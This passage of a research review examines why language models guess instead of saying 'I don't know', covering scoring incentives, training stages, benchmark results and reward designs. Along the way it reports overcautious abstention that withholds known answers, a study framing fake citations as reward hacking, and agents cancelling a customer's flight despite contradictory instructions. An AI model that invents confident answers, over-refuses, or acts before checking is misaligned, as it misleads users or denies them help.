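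One group of features promotes responses like "I can't answer that" and is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. A second group responds to familiar names and known answers, and suppresses the first. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the second group and the model answers basketball. When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the first group and the model replies that it doesn't know. The researchers confirmed the connection by switching on the second group during the question about Batkin, and the model then answered that he plays chess.

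A base model has little reason to have such a default, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for the role of assistant created it. If so, training on "I don't know" may work partly by strengthening the default, and may make the model abstain too often when recognition is too weak to override it. That might help explain Llama's collapse on ARC-Challenge, where one question, about farmers who hunt the hawks near their ranches, contains no famous name to recognise. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues did not look inside their models, and a circuit in Claude may not exist in Llama. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also found that abstention for lack of knowledge partly shares internal directions with the refusal of harmful requests, since steering a model along one changed the other.

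The circuit can also fail in the other direction, because a model can recognise a name without having the answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The model apparently had enough information about Karpathy to turn off the default, but not enough to answer the question.

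## OpenAI's 2025 argument that tests and training reward guessing

Claude 3.5 Haiku could have said that it didn't know instead of naming the wrong paper for Karpathy. In September 2025 Kalai, two other researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech proposed a general explanation for such guesses. They argue that pretraining leads a model to write falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Later training could remove them, but most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so developers have a reason to build models that guess.

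A model can guess even when told not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

The first half of the argument links writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them. A finite set of plausible statements is divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). A classifier receives one statement at a time and has to tell whether it is valid. Half the time the statement comes from the training text, which is all valid, and half the time it is picked at random from E.

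Any language model can do this job. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err(classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err(classifier) is how often the classifier is wrong. δ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and their total probability in the training text.

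The classifier in the proof can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classifier's test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err(classifier).

Suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text. This adds 15 percentage points to its error rate, because half of its test comes from the training text. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its probability on statements the classifier rejects. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together get at most |V|/|E|, which is tiny when errors far outnumber valid statements. The rest of the 30% must fall on errors.

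The theorem assumes clean training text, and training on real text, which is full of myths, should produce more errors. It does not assume a particular kind of neural network or that the model writes one token at a time. It requires δ to be small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities by a single factor would lower the pretraining penalty, so training should correct the mismatch.

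The 2024 framework that *Innovation* uses had no prompts. The 2025 version adds prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid response. The term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the term is about 0.5%.

### Birthdays that appear once

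Some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to have read the birthday to know it. Kalai and colleagues represent this by assigning each person a random birthday. Their bound depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of birthday mentions in the training text that are the only mention of that person's birthday.

Suppose a model is trained on a tiny text that mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, meaning birthdays that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Alan Turing devised an estimate that uses this rate to predict how often the next mention will be of somebody new. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern birthdays that weren't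 in the text. If the model guesses a date for one of these, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

The number of singletons, the birthdays a learner has read only once, indicates how many birthdays it has not read at all. The theorem doesn't claim that models get the singletons wrong, because it allows a learner to remember every one of them.

With N training examples, the full bound for birthdays is

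err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, it comes to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a learner with δ = 0 whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

A few admissions of ignorance in the training text don't solve the problem. When asked about an unfamiliar person, the same learner outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the text for that person, and otherwise picks a random date. It copies how often other people admit ignorance, which has little to do with what it has learned.

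Missing facts are only one source of errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's errors to a model poorly suited to the task, and a better model avoids that kind of error without having to abstain.

### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

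The theorem holds even for a model that always says "I don't know" and so never errs, because the bound subtracts δ. Suppose the training text answers birthday questions with "I don't know" 5% of the time. The model gives this response a probability of 100%, so δ is 0.95. Used as a classifier, the model rejects every true date, so twice its classification error rate is also 0.95. The two terms cancel, and the bound falls just below zero, so any model satisfies it.

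So the theorem applies to models that still match their training text in this respect. Post-training doesn't have to preserve that match, and GPT-4's loss of calibration suggests that it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids hallucination by answering only from a database and a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the paper, Santosh Vempala said that nothing in principle stops post-training from reducing hallucination to zero.

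δ compares a model with its training text at a single threshold, whereas calibration in the usual sense compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. A model can therefore have a large δ even if it judges its own answers well. The well-judged abstainer from the earlier example can have one because abstentions are far more common in its output than in ordinary text.

For unread birthdays, the cost of abstaining is also tiny. The model gives up one lucky guess for every 364 wrong dates it avoids.

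### Why binary scoring favours a guess

Models still guess after post-training, even though they could easily abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how answers are scored. Let q be the probability that a model's best answer is right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, answering earns q on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best response under binary scoring, whatever the model believes.

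A model with a search engine also scores better by guessing when the search finds nothing. The same is true in reinforcement learning with a binary reward, where the score directly changes the model. Leaderboards affect models less directly. Kalai and colleagues write on OpenAI's page about the paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but that scoreboards which count only accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess.

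### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Their remedy is to choose a threshold t and score answers as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A model that wants the best score should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain when it falls short. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) Setting t = 0 brings back binary scoring.

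The table applies the rule to the five invented models from the earlier example, each with 100 questions.

| Model | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser (46 right, 54 wrong) | 46 | −8 | −116 | −440 |
| Well-judged abstainer (40 right, 0 wrong) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Over-cautious model (25 right, 0 wrong) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Occasional guesser (43 right, 27 wrong) | 43 | 16 | −38 | −200 |
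| Better-informed guesser (80 right, 20 wrong) | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |

The over-cautious model always scores 15 points less than the well-judged abstainer, so the rule penalises withholding known answers as well as giving wrong ones. The guesser and the well-judged abstainer tie at t = 0.1, the chance that any given doubtful guess is right.

The better-informed guesser scores higher until t reaches two thirds and then falls behind. Neither model is better for every purpose, so somebody has to choose t. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. A model that follows the instructions can then do well at every threshold, a property they call *behavioural calibration*. Earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE exams also penalised wrong answers.

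"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also calls for this scoring in the established tests, arguing that a separate hallucination test would have little effect. It compares abstention with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One test can discourage that habit, since dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on every other test that counts only right answers.

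### How the main tests score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in mid-2025 to find out how common binary scoring is. They took eight from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. So an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

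The count of nine is accurate but somewhat overstates the problem. One of the nine, IFEval, tests whether a model can follow instructions, such as writing a summary of at least 300 words without commas, which rarely calls for answering "I don't know". Several others test mathematics or programming, where wrong answers usually come from bad reasoning rather than missing facts. The survey is strong evidence about what leaderboards reward, but it doesn't show how much this has changed any model's behaviour.

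Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that is no substitute for a penalty, since a well-calibrated model can still guess.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

On the page about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the company's test of short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | W / (1 − R) | Wrong among attempted |
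|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above the newer model. The newer model's rate of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower, and its rate of right answers only 2 points lower, so it lost about one right answer for every 25 wrong ones it avoided. The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the true ratio could be between about 1 to 16 and 1 to 50. If o4-mini had abstained on a random 51% of the questions, its rate of right answers would have fallen by about 12 points.

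The two models may differ in much more than their willingness to abstain, so this trade may be less favorable than it looks. The newer model may know more. If it could have answered 30% of the questions correctly by always guessing, abstaining lowered its accuracy by 8 points, and its extra knowledge hid most of that loss. The totals also don't show whether the lost answers were lucky guesses or facts the model reliably knew. A controlled experiment would train copies of one model with and without a reward for abstaining, then compare their answers question by question.

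The questions were also hard. A model that answers only 24% of them correctly has few right answers to lose by abstaining. The same was true of GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

gpt-5-thinking-mini still guesses too much by the paper's rule. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, it would score 22 − 26 = −4, while a model that never answered would score 0. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the model about a penalty, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

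### Missing knowledge and the wrong incentives

The 2025 paper *Incentives or Ontology?* rejects this whole approach and attributes hallucination to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It argues that incentives affect only how hallucination appears on the surface. As evidence, it reports that a base model still hallucinates when the incentives are removed.

Kalai and colleagues would expect that result too, since the first half of their argument predicts errors in base models whatever the tests reward. The rebuttal is right that no scoring rule can supply a birthday missing from a model's training data. But a model can say "I don't know" without knowing the birthday, and in the fine-tuning experiments, training ordinary transformers with "I don't know" labels greatly reduced their wrong answers. It often greatly reduced their right answers too, because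 the models also abstained on questions they could have answered correctly.

That judgement doesn't always require a large model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has the harder task of estimating how likely its answer is to be right.

A better criticism is that Kalai and colleagues never measure how much of the guessing comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they name both inability and incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. That paper compares questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at answering both, but an honest response looks different in each case.

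### One model for many thresholds

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for wrong answers depends on the user and the task, which is one reason they want to state the confidence threshold in the prompt. Stating the threshold only helps if a model can learn to follow it.

An early attempt, explicit risk thresholding, trained a model on prompts with randomly chosen thresholds and the corresponding penalties, but the model's hallucination rate hardly changed when the threshold did. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to the training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the group contains only two different rewards, the results do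 not depend on how far apart those rewards were.

Suppose six responses in a group of eight abstain and two are wrong. After division by the group's standard deviation, each wrong response scores −1.73 and each abstention +0.58, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Without the division, a wrong response scores −0.75 for a penalty of 1 and −6.75 for a penalty of 9. Most groups in training had only one or two distinct rewards, so the model received little information about the threshold.

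He and colleagues left out the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high thresholds. This scaling doesn't change which response is best, because it multiplies every reward for a question by the same positive number. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight tests. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

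The results for a larger model (30 billion parameters) show where the method works. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy on attempted questions fell below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Each cell compares training with a binary reward to training with the new method.

| Test | Right when it has to answer, binary → new | Shortfall in points, binary → new |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.9% → 27.3% | 22.1 → 0.0 |
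| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 9.4% → 8.3% | 37.2 → 36.8 |
| Average of eight tests | 52.3% → 52.4% | 13.0 → 8.3 |

The middle column is encouraging because the model kept its ability to answer. Users can recover nearly all of its guesses by setting the threshold to zero, so they can choose for each request whether to give up correct guesses. On factual recall, however, its answers were hardly more reliable than before. It abstained more often, which reduced its losses under a score that penalises errors, but it would still have scored higher by never answering. He and colleagues trained it on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, so the judgement it learned there may not transfer to obscure facts.

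Another approach has the model state its confidence and leaves the threshold to the user. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward over all thresholds, so training doesn't have to pick one. If every threshold counts equally, the reward for an answer with stated confidence s becomes

c − (s − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. The model earns most on average by stating its true chance of being right.

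### Users, raters and the next leaderboards

Wei Xing objected in The Conversation in 2025 that people may leave a product that often says "I don't know". A company could then have good commercial reasons to prefer a model that guesses over one that abstains perfectly, regardless of what leaderboards reward.

*Learning from AVA* (2026) gives some evidence of how users react to abstention, in this case users of an AI assistant for policy and development research. They generally welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work and preferred it to a speculative answer. One participant disagreed and said that if the assistant kept doing it, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another wanted it to suggest where else to look. The participants were using a specialist tool for professional work, and people asking casual questions may be less patient. What participants told researchers may also differ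 from what they would do.

The objection is strongest against a bare refusal to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention other ways to express uncertainty, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question. A model that can't give Kalai's exact birthday might still be confident enough to say "sometime in autumn". Abstention rates on SimpleQA are also a poor guide to everyday use, because few people use chatbots mainly for obscure trivia.

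Reforming the leaderboards might also leave preference training unchanged. The proof about binary scoring doesn't cover raters, who can reward an honest admission of ignorance or, if they like confident answers, a plausible invention. WildBench's grading instructions show that a ten-point scale can favour invention too. A new leaderboard would give a developer a reason to change what raters check and reward, but the developer would still have to make those changes. But OpenAI evidently didn't need to wait for new leaderboards, since it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions, while the usual tests still favoured guessing.

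Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that search a collection of documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8. A product that answers everything and gets 80% right scores zero. The products aren't told about the penalty, so the test measures their existing caution rather than their ability to follow a stated threshold. AA-Omniscience also deducts points for wrong answers. Both are new tests designed to measure reliability, whereas Kalai and colleagues wanted to change the scoring of established tests such as SWE-bench. SWE-bench still gives the same score for abstaining as for submitting a broken program repair.

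## Reasoning training and the loss of abstention on unanswerable questions

In reinforcement learning, developers mostly apply binary rewards to mathematics and programming problems that all have a solution. A model can complete this stage without training on any problem where "I don't know" would be rewarded.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured what such training does to abstention. They used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions:

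- 600 word problems that people had labelled unanswerable
- 246 competition problems that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had altered so that they no longer had a definite answer
- 1,032 factual questions from a collection called SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on only 30% of the word problems even before training, and on 8% after it. The other three models abstained on at most 1% after training. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so a lack of permission can't explain these low rates. However, a reply counted as an abstention only if the exact words "I don't know" appeared in the box for the final answer, so a reply of "the starting number is missing" would have counted as a hallucination.

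### The blackboard problem

In the original version of one of the altered problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and then erases one. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7.

The altered version doesn't say that the list starts with 1. A model with the standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers, which nothing in the problem supports. It then did the algebra correctly and confidently answered 37.

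A model that had also trained on unanswerable problems replied "I don't know", saying that infinitely many lists would fit. It was right that the problem has no unique answer, but only four lists fit. The count of remaining numbers must be a multiple of 17, and only 17, 34, 51 and 68 work, giving 37, 21, 40 and 7 as the erased number. The most helpful reply would have listed these four answers or asked where the list starts, but the reward gave no credit for either.

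### Making one training problem in ten unanswerable

To restore abstention, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by o3-mini. The model earned a point only for answering "I don't know" on these problems and only for the correct answer on the rest.

Suppose the model gives a problem a probability u of being unanswerable, and would have a probability q of solving it if it is answerable. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)q, so abstaining pays when

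u > (1 − u) · q.

If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should abstain only when q, its chance of solving an answerable problem, is below about 11%. In theory, then, the model loses few right answers under this reward. If half the problems are unanswerable, the same model should abstain on every problem it isn't certain to solve.

The table compares standard training with the 10% mixture. GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems, and AMC23 has 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

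| Model | Abstained, unanswerable word problems | Abstained, SelfAware | Right, GSM8K | Right, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

(The paper prints two of these differences wrongly. It gives Llama's fall on GSM8K as 1 point instead of 4, and the 1.5B model's gain on SelfAware as 15 points instead of 19.)

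Three of the four models learned to abstain, and this seems to have reduced their accuracy only modestly. The largest losses were on AMC23, but they are weak evidence that learning to abstain lowers accuracy. Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs, but seven points on that test is still only about three problems. The 1.5B model lost the most, 10 points, although it hardly abstained even on unanswerable mathematics. Something other than abstention must have caused most of that drop, and the same could be true of the other models.

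GSM8K has 1,320 problems, so a loss of 5 points there is harder to dismiss as chance. Shi and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained on problems they could have solved, so it is unclear whether the lost answers became abstentions or mistakes. If they became abstentions, the models probably knew most of the answers they withheld, because a guess at a word problem is rarely right.

Faulty training labels may have contributed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged that about 13% of those from o3-mini were not properly unanswerable. When an altered problem is still solvable, the reward teaches the model to withhold an answer. The 13% estimate is rough, because the two researchers agreed only moderately even after discussing their disagreements (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

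Larger shares of unanswerable problems in training reduce accuracy on answerable questions more, as the formula suggests. When half the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, though it barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 1.5B model needed a larger share to learn to abstain at all. When 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, it abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions without losing average accuracy.

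The SelfAware results are the most striking, because the models had practised abstaining only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. But they didn't test any answerable factual questions, although SelfAware contains some. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except solvable mathematics problems would also score close to 100%. The 99% therefore shows that the models abstain on unanswerable factual questions, but not that they can tell them from answerable ones.

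### What each training stage does

AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and they count asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise as abstaining. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating her weight.

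The paper compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention fell from 66% to 46% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 71% to 43% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The "24%" fall in the paper's summary is the average of these two drops, in percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by only 3 and 5 points.

At the reasoning stage, the developers of both reasoning models fine-tuned them on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model and did not use reinforcement learning. If those solutions nearly always end in an answer, imitating them could teach a model always to answer, much as supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can. The test procedure may also have exaggerated the drop in abstention, because Kirichenko and colleagues ended each reasoning model's thinking with a cue for a "Final Answer", which prompts the model to give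 one.

The Tülu 3 models make it easier to isolate the effect of each training stage, because the Allen Institute for AI released a copy after each one. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Stage completed | 8B: right | 8B: abstained when it should | 70B: right | 70B: abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Llama 3.1) | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
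| Preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Checkable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Preference training raised abstention by 10 points in both sizes of Tülu, although one might expect raters or reward models that favour confident answers to lower it. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then lowered it by 2 points in one size and 1 point in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation, but it is much smaller than the 20 and 28 points that the two reasoning models lost. Binary rewards evidently don't have to reduce abstention much. However, Tülu's final stage covered only mathematics and instructions that a program can check, and a longer or broader stage might do more harm.

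Tülu's post-training improved abstention on average but made it worse on questions that leave out necessary context, like the one about the dog. Most of this decline occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. Some of the gains elsewhere may be inflated, because Tülu's training data included examples from the same collection as part of the test.

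### More answers from o3, right and wrong

OpenAI (2025) reported a related change between two of its reasoning models in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes their safety tests. The PersonQA test asks for publicly available facts about people.

| Model | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: hallucination rate | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (older) | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
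| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini (smaller) | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

The card doesn't define the hallucination rate. On SimpleQA it is probably W, the share of all questions answered wrongly. Accuracy and the hallucination rate add up to nearly 100% there for o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI later reported that o4-mini abstained on 1% of that test. If the PersonQA rate is also W, o1 abstained on 37% of the questions and o3 on only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 would have given 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones.

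The doubled hallucination rate therefore came with more correct answers. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". Under the penalty rule from Kalai and colleagues, o3 scores higher than o1 when users set the minimum probability of a correct answer at 41% or lower, and o1 scores higher when they set it above that.

The comparison can't show how reasoning training affects a model that hasn't had it, because o1 is also a reasoning model. Willison (2025) also noted that PersonQA is an internal test and that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details about it.

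### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Newer models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The ordinary versions abstained on unanswerable questions more reliably than they answered the answerable ones, though four of the six pairs accounted for most of this difference. The reasoning versions were more reliable at answering than at abstaining, even when warned in the prompt that information might be missing.

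The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then kept reasoning. In a small study with 24 questions, people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to reason for longer on the unanswerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four models with a reward that penalises reasoning after the model has determined whether information is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little loss on answerable questions. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the gain may be smaller on questions from other sources.

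Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found a repair that needs even fewer resources. In one of their problems, a payphone charges 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the rate for the first sixteen minutes. Even when Qwen3-4B's reasoning included a statement that a premise was missing, the model still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

As a first remedy, Li and Gu used a two-sentence prompt to tell the model to answer if the question was answerable from the information given and otherwise to abstain. Their second remedy was to train the model on the payphone problem alone. The model wrote 32 attempts without the prompt, and they then trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of a frozen copy given the prompt. They repeated this ten times, using no correct answers or labels, and then tested the model without the prompt.

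| Model and method | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no change | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no change | 92.1% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt | 90.0% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on one problem | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |

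For Qwen3-4B, the prompt raised abstention on unanswerable questions by almost 28 points and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 0.3 points. Two sentences couldn't improve a model that much unless it could already recognise most of the gaps. The loss of abstention in these models therefore comes largely from what they do after recognising a gap, and it is easy to reverse.

The improvement depends on the choice of training problem, though. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate in the payphone problem, training on it no longer improved abstention. Training on each of six other unanswerable problems alone gave abstention rates between 47% and 83%, so a developer who picked one at random might gain much less. Some of the original failures were also replies that never finished reasoning rather than invented answers.

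All these comparisons except the prompting test change the model's parameters. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) instead tested 13 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The questions were about items added to the game Minecraft after March 2025, which the models should not have known about. When the models had no access to documents, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of the 13, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly raised it in none.

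Most of the lost abstentions became denials. In a run with documents, none of which mentioned copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B was asked how much protection the armour gives and replied that there was no such item in the game. This is like saying that Dr Mara Venn doesn't exist, instead of saying that one knows of nobody by that name. Thakur and colleagues count denials as failures because the model has no grounds for them, and this one was also false. When they counted denials as abstentions, the finding about reasoning changed. AbstentionBench gives credit for pointing out a false premise, so the two tests could score the same reply differently.

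### Abstaining with a useful question

If a question leaves out a dog's weight, "I don't know" is an unhelpful reply to the owner, who could easily weigh the dog. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain and also say what information is missing. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems from Shi and colleagues, about 30% of which are unanswerable.

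On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. For example, if a problem defines x and asks for x² + y, the model should say that y is undefined, not ask for more detail about x. A small language model judged each explanation by comparing it with a reference. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining lost 1.

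| Training | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full, but no unanswerable examples | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Full | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Full, but no penalty for abstaining on answerable problems | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

Before training, the model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. After the full training, it abstained more than three times as often on the unanswerable ones and usually explained the problem correctly. The model learned to give these explanations mainly from the fine-tuning examples. Removing those examples lowered the rate of correct explanations to 8.5%, while removing only the reward for explanations lowered it to 50.2%.

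Liang and colleagues say that the model kept its performance on answerable questions, and it did score 8.4 points higher than the untrained model. The second row is a fairer comparison, because it shows what similar training achieves when the model doesn't learn to abstain. Compared with that row, the full version gave 10.3 points fewer right answers and 9.6 points fewer wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, just over half of the answers it gave up were right. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since several of the source datasets are multiple-choice, but the model still lost far more right answers for each wrong one it avoided than Li and Gu's did with a prompt. The two studies used different models and tests, and a 3-billion-parameter model may be less able to tell a hard problem from an impossible one.

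The full-scale models DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but only R1's main training was reinforcement learning for reasoning. On the same test, R1 abstained on 52.2% of the unanswerable questions and V3 on 58.4%. On a second test, R1 abstained on 9.1% and V3 on 31.2%, while R1 answered 83.4% of the answerable questions correctly and V3 77.5%.

Asking first matters more when a model can take actions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the model should carry out one and decline or query the other. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline or query. Some cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign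 appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the model had seen it. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved at holding back by 13 and 22 points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but held back less.

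## Rewards that give abstention its own value: TruthRL, KARL and stated confidence

The simplest fix for binary rewards is to score an abstention higher than a wrong answer but lower than a right one. TruthRL (Wei et al., September 2025) uses this scoring, and KARL (Gao et al., April 2026) modifies it. Both methods greatly reduced wrong answers to factual questions, but they differ in how many right answers they lose. Some models trained with such rewards stopped answering.

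### One group of eight answers

Both methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm whose handling of penalties He and colleagues criticised. It samples a group of answers to each question, often eight, and turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. GRPO also limits how much any single update can change the model and, like PPO, penalises drift from the starting model.

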